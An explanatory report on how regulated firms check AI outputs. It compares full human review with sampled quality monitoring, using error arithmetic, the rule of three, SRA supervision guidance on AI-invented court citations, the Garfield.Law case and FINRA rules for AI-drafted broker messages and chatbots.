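# Human review and quality monitoring of AI outputs in regulated work

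## Two ways to check AI work, and what each can achieve

Law firms, banks, insurers and hospitals use AI systems to draft letters, score transactions, sort documents and recommend decisions. These organizations answer for the results whether a person or a machine produced them, so they need a way to find the machine's mistakes. An output here means a single item that a person can check by itself, such as a letter, a score, an alert or a decision. There are broadly two ways to check outputs. In individual review, a staff member checks each output before it takes effect and can change or reject it. In quality monitoring, staff check a sample of outputs and track error measures to learn how well the whole system performs.

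Both practices are much older than AI. A pharmacist who checks every prescription before handing it over does individual review. A dairy that sends a few bottles from each day's run to a laboratory does quality monitoring. The test results come too late to help a customer who has already drunk the milk, but they can show the dairy that a pasteuriser is running too cool, which looking at single bottles on the doorstep would not reveal.

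Testing means running the system on cases with known correct answers, before release and after each change. The results are reliable only while live cases resemble the test cases. Drift is a change in the inputs or the system that makes earlier test results unreliable. For example, a firm that tested its complaints software on last year's complaints will encounter drift when it launches a new product.

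The word "calibration" causes trouble, because people use it for three separate activities:

- Confidence calibration is the match between the confidence a system states and how often it is right. A weather forecaster has it if rain falls on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance.
- Threshold setting is the choice, from test data, of the score above or below which an output goes to a person. Airport staff do this when they adjust a metal detector so that a knife sets it off and a zip does not.
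- Reviewer calibration means having reviewers judge the same cases and comparing them with an agreed answer, so that they apply one standard. Exam boards do it with a batch of common scripts before marking begins.

A supplier who promises a "calibrated" system is usually referring to the system's stated confidence, not to whether the buyer's reviewers agree with each other.

Comparisons of the methods use the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices, and residual error, which is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after checking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook signs that it is wrong, is one cause of a low catch rate. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments with AI-drafted replies to patients.

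### Four levels of human involvement

Financial regulators have a finer scale for how much say a person has over an output. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. It is non-binding and covers every type of AI system over its full life, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four levels, which are easiest to see with an insurer whose system drafts letters to customers:

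- Human in control. The system cannot act alone, and the person uses its output or ignores it at will. The claims handler asks for a draft and may write her own letter instead.
- Human in the loop. The system acts only if a person approves. The letter waits until the handler presses "send".
- Human on the loop. The system acts unless a person disapproves. The letter leaves at five o'clock unless the handler stops it.
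- Human out of the loop. The system acts without human involvement, and the letter leaves at once.

The upper two levels amount to individual review. With nobody in the loop, a firm can rely only on testing and quality monitoring. "On the loop" could be either. If the handler reads the queue before five o'clock, it is individual review with a different default, and if she only glances at a dashboard, it is monitoring. The scale records who has the last word on an output but not how carefully that person checks it, so a handler who approves a letter every four seconds is still formally in the loop. IOSCO's toolkit treats human oversight as a widely accepted safeguard against invented content, but warns that overseers may rely too much on the system and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately.

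The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for the financial system, published final guidance for banks and other financial firms in October 2026 that allows for a similar range. Some uses need a person to approve every decision, and La Prensa's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* gives the example of approving a health insurance claim. In other uses, staff respond to alerts or step in only when they distrust a result. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) must seek approval.

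Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the FSB suggested overall accountability matters more than checking outputs one at a time. On this view, human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and a bank should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as it would have done before the technology arrived. This is compatible with the October guidance, since a firm can take responsibility for a whole process and still have people approve its riskiest steps. But it raises the question of how much a person checking outputs at the end of a process can achieve, which is largely a matter of arithmetic.

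### The capacity limit

Suppose V outputs arrive each month, each needs L minutes of review, and staff have C minutes available. Staff can thoroughly review every output only if V × L ≤ C. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) is a theoretical paper that starts from this inequality and covers institutions such as patent offices and courts, which must accept whatever the public sends them.

L is easy to underestimate. Naito divides it into identifying the kind of statement (a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation), judging it by the standard for that kind, and acting on the result. A manager who times only the reading will leave out the rewriting. A more accurate system does not shorten every step. Judging does tend to get faster, but largely because reviewers who seldom meet an error check less, and they then miss a disproportionate share of the rare errors that remain.

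When the load exceeds capacity, reviewers either leave some outputs unread or give each one less attention, so they catch a smaller share of the errors. The firm may well not notice, because only the errors they find enter the records. If the system produces V outputs a month, a share p of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of those, they find Vpd errors a month and miss Vp(1 − d). A drop in corrections can mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking, and nobody can tell which from the correction log alone.

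Hiring more reviewers helps, but not for long if the load keeps compounding. Naito calculates that if load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. This result applies to bodies open to anyone. He exempts, for example, a hospital whose fixed staff make AI-assisted diagnoses, because its caseload sets the volume. An insurer likewise decides how many letters its system writes, so it avoids the runaway growth, but the inequality still applies to it.

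The best evidence on what reviewers do when time runs short comes from work that didn't involve AI. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied the US Patent Office, where each promotion up the pay scale cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by roughly 10 to 15%. For applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2 hours. Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's work with that same examiner's earlier work.

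As the hours roughly halved, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and less often rejected an invention as obvious, the most laborious kind of rejection. They also granted more patents. The grant rate averaged 68% and rose by about 19 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by about 10 points after accounting separately for years of experience. The additional patents also looked weaker. Applicants granted a US patent by a promoted examiner were less likely to get one for the same invention from the European and Japanese offices, which apply broadly similar criteria and spend more on each application.

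Promotion changes more than the time allowed for each review. Junior examiners need a colleague with full signing authority to review their decisions, and the top promotions remove that requirement, so lighter scrutiny might account for some of the rise in the grant rate there. But the rate also rose at the lower promotions, where the requirement stayed in place. Growing leniency with age is a poor explanation too, because examiners who stayed long enough in one grade eventually granted fewer patents, until the next promotion raised the rate again. One weakness of the study is that it didn't count invalid patents directly, but assumed that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly.

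The direction of the error deserves attention. A US examiner must grant the patent unless she can set out reasons for refusing it, so running out of time means granting. A reviewer of AI drafts usually sits in the same position: approval takes a click, and rejection takes an explanation or a rewrite. It seems reasonable to expect that squeezing her time will produce more approvals, rather than a scatter of mistakes in both directions. (The Patent Office, incidentally, checks its own staff both ways. It has seniors review every junior decision, and it works out each examiner's error rate from a sample of her work.)

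### How much error remains

Under full individual review, a wrong output survives only if the reviewer misses it, so residual error is p(1 − d).

If staff check a random share s of outputs before release, a wrong output gets through when it falls outside the sample, with probability 1 − s, or when it is sampled and the reviewer misses it, with probability s(1 − d). These probabilities add up to 1 − sd, so residual error is p(1 − sd). With s = 1, this is the formula for full review. If staff check the sample only after release, the errors in it have already reached customers, so residual error at release is p. The formulas for full review and for sampling before release both assume that reviewers correct the errors they catch and don't introduce errors into correct outputs.

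This example uses invented figures for an insurer that sends 10,000 letters a month, 2% of them wrong. In full review, staff spend 3 minutes on each letter and catch 60% of the errors. In sample review, they read 5% of the letters, spend 15 minutes on each, and catch 95% of the errors in those letters. The last two columns show both methods after the insurer has repaired a fault in the system and cut the error rate to 0.5%.

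| | Full review | 5% sample | 5% sample after the repair | Full review after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters drafted | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Letters read | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Staff hours | 500 | 125 | 125 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 120 | about 10 | about 2 | 30 |
| Errors left | 80 | about 190 | about 48 | 20 |

The sample is close to useless as a filter, because it stops only about ten of the 200 wrong letters. But the 125 hours of review give the firm an estimate of the error rate and about ten carefully examined mistakes each month, which may be enough to show that, for example, the system misreads one type of policy. If the firm then fixes that fault, about 48 wrong letters go out in each later month. That is fewer than the 80 that got past full review, and the checking takes a quarter of the staff time.

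Full review can lead to the same repair if somebody records and sorts the errors it finds, which number 120 a month compared with the sample's ten. After the repair, full review still takes 500 hours, but it leaves 20 errors, again fewer than sampling does. The case for monitoring therefore rests on the time it saves and on what it reveals about the error rate. From a quick review of every letter, a firm learns that at least 1.2% were wrong, but not the true rate, because the reviewers cannot count the errors they missed. A firm with enough staff time for both might keep full review and have a second person slowly reread a random 5% of the letters the first reviewers passed.

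Monitoring does better than full review without repair only if two conditions hold. First, the errors must share a cause that someone can fix. Second, the repair must bring the error rate below about 0.84%, which means removing nearly six errors in ten, so that the sample leaves fewer than 80 errors. If the 200 wrong letters contain 200 unrelated slips, no such repair exists, and the firm sends out about 190 wrong letters every month for as long as it relies on the sample.

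The harm done before the repair must also be tolerable. During the month before the repair, sampling lets through about 110 more wrong letters than full review would. Afterwards it lets through about 32 fewer a month, so the firm needs between three and four months after the repair to make up the difference. Over a whole year, sampling results in fewer wrong letters only if the repair is made within about 2.7 months. This calculation also counts all errors equally, whether a letter gives the wrong office hours or wrongly tells a patient that she has no cover for an operation.

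The estimate is rough. For a random sample of n outputs, the 95% margin of error on an error rate p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 letters and a rate of 2%, that gives plus or minus 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.8% and 3.2%. Halving the margin requires four times the sample. The same calculation applies to reviews of hospital patient records. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting such research, cites a Swedish team that expected preventable harm in 5% of admissions and chose 2,000 records to measure it to within one percentage point. The team drew extra records because it expected one in ten to be missing or incomplete. The insurer could reach a similar precision by pooling several months of samples, as long as nothing about the system or the letters changed during that time.

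### When the sample contains no errors

If n random checks find no errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. A sample with no errors therefore does not justify reporting an error rate of zero.

If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no error in n independent checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. At the 5% level, the highest rate compatible with a clean sample is the solution of (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the approximation for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15% against an exact 14%. The paper criticises surgeons who claimed that keyhole operations were safe because their own series contained no disasters. It applies the rule to published series in which no patient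 had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and finds the results compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

For the insurer, 500 clean letters put the ceiling on the error rate at 0.6%, or up to 60 wrong letters a month. It would need 3,000 clean checks to lower the ceiling to 0.1%. At 15 minutes each, these would take 750 hours, more than the 500 hours needed to read every letter quickly. Monitoring takes little time when errors are common enough to show up, but proving that a serious error is very rare takes so many checks that a firm needing such proof every month may save no time.

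The rule also comes with conditions that are easy to break:

- The checks must be independent and the error rate constant, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* on the rule notes. After drift, a clean sample from the spring says little about the autumn.
- Reviewers must be able to recognise an error when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone faced with a report of zero harmful events to ask how thorough the detection was. For a catch rate d the ceiling becomes 3/(nd), so 500 clean letters read at a 60% catch rate support a claim of 1%, not 0.6%.
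- Each subgroup needs its own count. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the rule separately to age and gender groups. If the insurer's 500 letters divide evenly among ten types, the ceiling for any one type is 6%.

The 3/n figure is a worst case, not an estimate. A team that finds no errors in 100 checks has a ceiling of 3%, and a team that finds none in 1,000 has a ceiling of 0.3%, but the ceilings differ only because the second team checked more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against comparing options by such ceilings and notes that combining several of them makes the result even more pessimistic.

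### Features of an output that bear on the choice

InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB's guidance ties the level of oversight to the importance and risk of each use, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. IOSCO's toolkit covers how severe the harm could be, how many clients it could reach and whether the firm could put it right. Those are mostly judgements about whole systems. For a single type of output, the arithmetic above suggests five factors to consider.

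- Severity. The worse one error is, the less a firm can afford the months in which monitoring is still finding the fault.
- Reversibility. A wrong letter that a second letter can correct may be a fair price for learning about the system. An operation is not, and nor is a document sent to the other side in a lawsuit if its contents cannot be unlearned.
- Volume. Large numbers strain the capacity limit, and they also supply the samples from which monitoring learns. A firm that produces forty outputs a month will learn very little by sampling them and may as well read them all.
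- Ease of checking. If a reviewer can compare an output with a record in seconds, full review is cheap and its catch rate probably high, and software may be able to do the comparison. If a proper check means redoing the work, a three-minute look is mostly ceremony, and the firm will learn more from a small sample read slowly. Where the system's stated confidence has proved trustworthy, it can help choose which outputs get the slow reading.
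- Legal requirement. Where a statute or regulator demands that a person decide each case, no error rate, however low, entitles the firm to switch to sampling. Other rules leave more room. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in Naito's summary, calls for people who can monitor a high-risk system and detect and address anomalies, a description that a well-run monitoring team might meet better than a row of tired reviewers.

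## Law firms in England: checking every document, then a sample

A law firm in England and Wales largely decides how much of its staff's work a senior person checks. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, publishes guidance on making that decision. It added a passage on AI in June 2026, but nearly all the rest of the guidance is about supervising people. A firm that wants to check only a sample of its AI outputs therefore has to work out how rules for trainees and paralegals apply to software.

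### When a sample is enough

Under the SRA's *Effective supervision*, firms do not have to check a fixed percentage of anyone's work. They should weigh the risks, and the SRA lists eight factors:

- the harm to clients if the work is defective, for example where someone could go to prison or face deportation, or would have little chance of redress
- any legal rule about who may do the work
- the amount of judgement the work takes
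- the vulnerability of the clients
- the experience, competence and workload of the people doing it
- the time the supervisor has
- whether supervisor and staff work in the same place
- the other help available to staff, including standardised processes.

A supervisor might need some awareness of every file when the work is high-risk, but a small sample might be reasonable when the work is broadly low risk and standardised. Awareness of a file doesn't require reviewing every output, since a supervisor can know what a case is about and how far it has got without reading every letter. Firms that want a person to check certain documents before they go out therefore need a separate rule. The SRA passes on, as good practice, one firm's suggestion that a partner or senior solicitor sign off every court document before it is filed.

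Whether to check every file or a sample is likely to depend most on the potential harm to clients, the judgement involved and the competence of the person doing the work. A trainee needs a larger share of their work checked than someone with a long record of doing similar work well.

The SRA illustrates the rules with fictional firms. One of them, Firm K, does a large volume of high-risk work, some of it legal aid, and checks a small sample because no supervisor could realistically see every file. The SRA would not accept high volume as a reason for checking so few files. A firm whose business depends on junior staff doing high-risk work has to pay for enough supervision, so Firm K must add review hours.

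Firm A brings low-value injury claims after road accidents. One solicitor supervises three legal executives, who manage five paralegals. The solicitor writes all the standard documents, tracks figures such as average case length, settlements, complaints and audit scores, and adjusts the audits as the team's experience and workload change. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the SRA thinks such an arrangement could comply.

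Firm A also handles some documents differently from others. Its staff may draft the letters instructing a medical expert and summarise the expert's report, but the solicitor personally decides whether the report is adequate and whether it helps the claim. A firm could divide AI outputs in the same way, checking a sample of the summaries but having a person decide on every report.

Any sample must include work that the supervisee did not bring to the supervisor. People ask for help with problems they know about, so the files they bring forward seldom contain the mistakes they are unaware of. In one of the SRA's fictional cases, six paralegals at a conveyancing firm used a template to advise clients about a housing developer's leases. The developer changed its standard terms, but the firm kept the old template, and the paralegals did not realise that they had to read the leases as well. Their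 supervising partner looked at current work only when a paralegal brought her a tricky question. The error continued for more than five years, through several client complaints, and the firm had to pay compensation and a £15,000 fine.

The partner would probably have found the fault by checking a few randomly chosen files, provided that she compared each letter with the lease. Every letter would have passed a comparison with the template.

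The SRA asks for a "meaningful" sample but gives no number. By the rule of three, even if a supervisor finds no errors in 30 files, the error rate could still be about 10%, so a supervisor who reads a few files a month will mainly find common faults.

### What the guidance requires for AI

The guidance covers AI in two short paragraphs near the end. Firms and solicitors should consider how to supervise work effectively when AI has produced it or helped with it, and should give the outputs "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised individual, such as a solicitor, must keep ultimate responsibility for any legal service that a firm delivers with AI. The SRA refers firms to its innovation web page for more information. The two paragraphs do not mention monitoring, testing or calibration, and they do not distinguish between types of output.

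It is unclear whether "appropriate" review can mean checking only a sample. The general part of the guidance permits sampling of low-risk, standardised work, and the AI passage does not withdraw that permission. Allowing samples also fits the SRA's approach of setting standards and letting firms choose how to meet them. A cautious firm could still conclude that a person must look at every output. A firm that relies on sampling should record its reasons, since solicitors must be able to justify their decisions to the SRA.

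The SRA rewrote the guidance because of the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Mazur* in March 2026. According to Legal Futures, the SRA's earlier position was that staff without authorisation could only support a lawyer who was conducting litigation. The court held that these staff may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised person, who remains responsible. That person can delegate one task at a time or set up a standard process in which staff refer anything unusual to the supervisor.

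A law firm could organise an AI system in much the same way, with the software handling routine steps and passing unusual cases to a solicitor. But *Mazur* was about people, and the guidance does not extend it to software. The principle that the solicitor remains responsible clearly does carry over, because AI has no legal personality and cannot take on that responsibility. A solicitor who uses AI to prepare a claim should be able to show that they directed the case.

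*Why AI governance matters*, an article by Roth, an SRA policy manager, comes closer to describing quality monitoring. Roth advises firms to map where they use AI and what could go wrong at each stage. They can then change the tool or add a step where a person checks the result, and they should review these measures regularly. Roth does not suggest error measures or sample sizes, so a firm would have to choose its own.

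### Why every court citation needs its own check

Court citations are the one type of output that the SRA leaves firms no real room to sample. In its 17 August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), the SRA says solicitors should be assured that every case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. Language models can invent cases that look convincing, and lawyers have cited such cases in court.

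The best-known example is *Ayinde*, a 2025 High Court judgment that dealt with two such cases together. In the case that gave the judgment its name, the solicitor and the barrister faced an application to make them pay wasted legal costs, and the court referred both to their regulators. Under the judgment, a lawyer who puts false citations before a court is likely to be referred to a regulator, whether the citations came from unchecked AI or elsewhere. The SRA adds that relying on AI would not be a suitable defence, and that a supervisor may also be in breach if a junior's false citations reach the court without adequate review.

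Large firms have made the same mistake. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), Pinsent Masons cited an insolvency rule that did not exist. The error came from a junior lawyer's AI research, according to Legal Cheek's *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* (2026). Legal Futures' *SRA warns profession over AI misuse amidst investigations* describes failures of supervision as central to the case. The firm reported itself to the SRA, as Slaughter and May's *first court case win for ai powered law firm* notes.

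An error rate that would be tolerable in routine letters is too high for citations. If a system invents one citation in a hundred, a written argument with 20 citations has about an 18% chance of containing at least one fake. If it contains exactly one, a solicitor who checks five of the 20 at random will miss it three times out of four. A sample taken after filing could reveal that the system invents cases, but by then the false case is already before the judge.

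A solicitor can quickly look up whether a case exists, and software can help. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer, because somebody has to read it. Other drafting errors are even harder to catch. One interviewee told the Law Gazette that the growing problem is the plausible clause that is wrong for the matter in hand, since it looks just like correct work. A firm that responds to *Ayinde* by looking up every citation may still miss many errors of that kind.

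The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, the Law Gazette reported. It is investigating issues that include citations, supervision and confidentiality, so not all 42 reports concern false citations. They can't be turned into an error rate either, because there is no count of the legal documents that lawyers prepared with AI over the same period. Some of the reports came from senior judges and others from solicitors who reported themselves, so an error that nobody noticed would not be among them. Solicitors Journal's *Inside the growing judgement gap*, an opinion piece, counts 64 UK cases of confirmed or suspected AI hallucination in court filings. It's fair to conclude that false citations get past firms' existing checks, but a firm can't work out how often from either figure.

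### Garfield.Law: the plan to move from full review to sampling

Garfield.Law avoids the citation problem by not letting its system handle case law. The SRA authorised it in May 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. It recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000, mostly for small businesses. A client uploads invoices and contracts, and the system drafts a polite reminder for £2, a formal letter before action or a claim form. If the debtor fights the claim, the system can also produce witness statements and a trial bundle.

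The SRA checked several safeguards before it authorised the firm. The system cannot propose case law, and it takes each step only after the client has approved that step. The firm also agreed to closer oversight of claims during the launch phase to identify problems early.

Garfield's founders, former commercial litigator Philip Young and physicist Daniel Long, described the system in the American Arbitration Association's August 2025 interview, *Garfield Law*. A rule-based program controls what the language model can do. Ordinary code, not the model, applies fixed rules such as the £10,000 limit and the deadline for bringing a claim. Garfield also shows the client what it has taken from each document, such as the company number on an invoice, and the client can correct it.

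The team tests Garfield by having a language model play a client who has a small debt to recover, or who turns out not to have one, and checking whether Garfield classifies the claim correctly. The team can run many of these conversations in parallel. Long said that testing took more of the team's time than building the product. The team also uses language models to look for signs that something went wrong in real clients' sessions, and it meets the SRA every quarter.

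Client approval means that each document is reviewed individually, but by someone who usually knows the facts and not the law. A plumber knows whether he fitted the boiler and what he charged, but probably not whether the claim form puts his case correctly in law. Young likewise says that the client checks the facts and the lawyer is responsible for the arguments and presentation. That leaves the legal content to the code and to Young, who is answerable to the SRA for everything the system produces.

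At Garfield.Law's launch, Young told Legal IT Insider (*UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*) that he was checking everything before it went out and would move over time to "a risk-based sampling approach". The Law Gazette observed that checking everything would clearly not be viable if the system became widely used.

It is unclear whether Young has moved from checking every document to checking a sample. In the August 2025 interview, a host introduced him as the solicitor who reviews all of the platform's outputs. In June 2026, *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (Owens, 2026) reported that Garfield had prepared every document for a trial without any human lawyer involvement. This could mean that Young had stopped reading the documents, but it could just as well mean that no lawyer drafted them. The phrase comes from a news article and is weak evidence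 that the firm has changed its controls.

The volume of work has probably not forced Young to switch from checking every document to checking a sample. By the firm's count, which Slaughter and May repeat, clients started more than 600 claims in just over a year, or roughly 50 a month. If each claim produced six documents and Young spent five minutes on each, he would need about 25 hours a month. At 5,000 claims a month, the same checking would take 2,500 hours and need more than fifteen full-time reviewers.

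Evidence about the quality of Garfield's documents is limited. According to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, a freelance consultant who had paid Garfield about £400 won £7,000 in unpaid fees on 14 May 2026, after a three-hour trial at Wandsworth County Court. Garfield had drafted four witness statements and answered a counterclaim, and the other side had a solicitor and a barrister with every reason to look for mistakes. But this was a single case, it depended on an oral agreement, and a human barrister argued it. The firm also reports that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for clients. That figure doesn't measure how many documents contained errors, since a debtor may well pay after receiving a flawed letter.

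Young's own corrections would be much better evidence for a move to sampling. While he reads every document to protect the early clients, he can also record how many of each type he had to change, and why. If he read 300 payment reminders in a row and found nothing wrong, the error rate for reminders would probably be no higher than about 1%, as long as he notices errors. One of the firm's consultant solicitors could test whether he does by rereading some of the reminders he passed. Young could then sample the reminders and go on reading every witness statement.

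### Do rules for supervising people suit software?

The sampling rules are older than the AI passage. The SRA wrote them for human supervisees, and they appeared in much the same words in its guidance before *Mazur*. One objection to applying them to AI is that a software fault can affect every file of a certain kind on the same day, whereas a paralegal's mistakes mostly stay in her own files. The fault will also recur until somebody changes the system, while a paralegal can avoid repeating a mistake once a supervisor has explained it.

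Past performance is also a less reliable guide for a drafting tool than for an experienced paralegal, because the supplier can replace the model behind the tool overnight. The firm's earlier samples then come from a system it no longer uses. The SRA also wants supervision always to include some direct discussion between the supervisor and the person supervised, which has no obvious equivalent for software.

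Much of this objection is right, but repetition also makes a fault easier to find. If a fault affects one file in ten, a random sample of 30 files has a 96% chance of including at least one affected file, whether the firm has 1,000 files or 100,000. If the fault affects one file in a thousand, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling is therefore good at finding the widespread faults the objection describes, but likely to miss rare ones. Fixing a widespread fault once can protect all later files. The firm must also correct the affected files that went out before anyone read the sample, so it has reason to sample often and to check more outputs before release when the system is new or has just changed.

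People also repeat errors across files. The conveyancing firm's template put the same wrong advice into letter after letter, and no AI was involved. In another fictional case, 12 paralegals at a claims firm worked from a process map, and some sent standard letters without considering information defendants had already supplied. When the SRA investigated, the firm hired three more full-time lawyers, retrained the paralegals and had supervisors pick live files at random from every case handler each month. It still received a £30,000 fine.

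With some translation, these rules give a firm a reasonable plan for software:

| Supervising a paralegal | Monitoring an AI system |
|---|---|
| Sample files from every case handler | Sample every type of document, and every version of the system |
| Include work she did not offer for checking | Include outputs that the system did not flag as doubtful |
| Check more while she is inexperienced | Check more after any change to the model, the templates or the law |
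| Explain the mistake to her | Repair the fault, then rerun old cases to see whether it has gone |

The row on flagged outputs is easy to neglect. Many systems can refer doubtful cases to a person. Like the tricky questions that the conveyancing paralegals took to their partner, these referrals can't serve as the sample, because they leave out every case in which the system was confident and wrong.

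The guidance has no real counterpart to testing. A firm can test a drafting system on 500 old claims overnight whenever the law changes, which it could not do with a paralegal. But when a language model simulates the client, as at Garfield, it may make the same mistake as the model handling the claim, and the test will then pass despite the error.

Language models tend to invent citations, but each false case is different, so finding one doesn't help a solicitor find the next, as it would with a repeating fault. Checking a sample can help estimate how often a system invents cases, but not whether a particular unchecked citation is real. Every citation therefore needs individual review, even at a firm that samples everything else.

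Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate writing in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), thinks firms concentrate too much on outputs. She argues that output checking is "not a primary control", and that after a failure the SRA is likely to ask why the firm chose the system and what risks it identified before buying it. This is a prediction, and it is hard to reconcile with guidance whose only concrete requirement about AI is human review of outputs. But she has a point about evidence, because a firm whose only record is a reviewer's initials on each letter would struggle to show why it trusted the system in the first place.

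Careful selection does not show how well a tool performs once staff are using it. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, found that audit firms did not formally measure the effect of their AI tools on audit quality. Such a firm may have had good reasons to buy a tool and still be unable to tell whether its work has got better or worse since.

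## Messages from US brokers: review that depends on the audience

The SRA lets a law firm weigh the risks and decide how much to check. US brokers have less freedom. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for its member brokerage firms, decides much of this for them, mainly according to how many ordinary investors will receive a message. Its system suits fixed texts such as advertisements and letters, including those that AI drafts, but it works much less well for a chatbot, which writes a new answer for each customer.

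### How the rules sort messages

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, usually called Rule 2210, divides written messages into three categories:

- Retail communications reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered principal, meaning a supervisor with the appropriate FINRA qualification, must approve each one before the firm uses it.
- Correspondence reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. The firm may review it after sending.
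- Institutional communications go only to institutional investors, such as government bodies, other brokers and workplace pension plans with at least 100 participants. The firm writes its own procedures for a principal's review, which may also come afterwards.

Some retail communications are exempt from advance approval. They include posts on interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Firms supervise these the same way they supervise correspondence. Communications in every category must be fair and balanced, and firms may not make false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

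FINRA's *3110. Supervision* (Rule 3110) sets the terms for reviewing correspondence. A firm must review incoming and outgoing messages to identify complaints, customers' instructions, money and securities, and any subject that other rules require it to review. It decides how much of the rest to review based on risk. It can read a sample, and the rule sets no sampling rate. If the firm doesn't review everything before use, it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check that staff follow the procedures.

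The firm must also keep a record of who reviewed which message, when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A principal can delegate some of the work to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it.

The latest amendment listed in the text of Rule 2210, which sets these approval rules, took effect in August 2019. On 15 October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, approved an amendment that lets brokers project an investment's performance or state a target return, which Rule 2210 had generally prohibited. FINRA had not yet announced when the amendment would take effect, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*.

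The amendment changes what a message may contain, but not who approves it. According to Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026), a firm needs procedures to ensure that a projection is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience. A public chatbot answers anyone who uses it, so a firm would have trouble showing that it had chosen an audience.

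### A marketing page, an email and a chatbot

The rules are the same whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), FINRA reminded firms that existing requirements apply to generative AI, including AI features in third-party products. The notice created no new requirements.

Suppose a broker uses AI to write a web page promoting a mutual fund. The page is a retail communication, so a principal must approve it before it goes online. The firm must also file it with FINRA within ten business days of first use, or at least ten business days beforehand if the firm is in its first year of membership. AI makes little difference here because the principal reads the same finished text that customers see. A page that only explained how a retirement account works would not need advance approval or filing.

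An AI-drafted email from a financial adviser to one client is correspondence. The adviser reads the draft and presses "send", which puts a human in the loop on IOSCO's scale, but this reading is not the supervisory review that Rule 3110 requires. A principal, or someone working for one, may look at the email later or may never select it for review.

The category can change without anyone noticing. If the adviser sends the draft to 30 clients in the same month, it becomes a retail communication, which should have been approved before it went out. AI tools make this easier to do by accident, since an adviser can ask for 30 lightly personalised versions as easily as one.

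In May 2024, FINRA published guidance on how firms should supervise chatbots. Chatbot messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them, and the firm must supervise them accordingly. FINRA did not specify in this guidance whether firms should count each answer separately or count all versions of an answer together.

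If 30 customers ask about a fund's fee and the chatbot gives them all the same two promotional sentences, those sentences have reached more than 25 retail investors without a principal's approval. If the chatbot words each answer differently, each one looks like correspondence, even though they all give the same information and repeat any mistake in it.

For fixed texts, the number of readers is a sensible guide to how much harm a mistake can do. A wrong fee misleads more people on a web page than in an email to one client. The number of readers is a poor guide for a chatbot, because each answer has one reader but a fault in the system can affect thousands. Treating every answer as correspondence therefore understates the risk, but treating them all as retail communications would require a principal to approve text that is generated only after a customer asks a question.

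Holding each answer for approval is hardly practical either. At a hypothetical 5,000 conversations a day and three minutes each, principals would need 250 hours a day for review, the work of about 31 people. Customers would also have to wait for answers they expect within seconds.

A firm can avoid much of the problem by keeping its chatbot from making recommendations or promotional statements. The chatbot's answers then fall under the correspondence rules, however many people receive them. Maintaining this limit takes some effort because customers will ask which account they should open. If the chatbot recommends a security or an account to a retail customer, a separate SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, also applies.

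Firms must also capture, acknowledge and respond to all written complaints, including those that customers send to a chatbot. A firm that reads a random 5% of conversations will miss about 95% of the complaints, so it needs a way to search every conversation for them, even if it reviews only a sample of the chatbot's answers.

### What approval before use lets through

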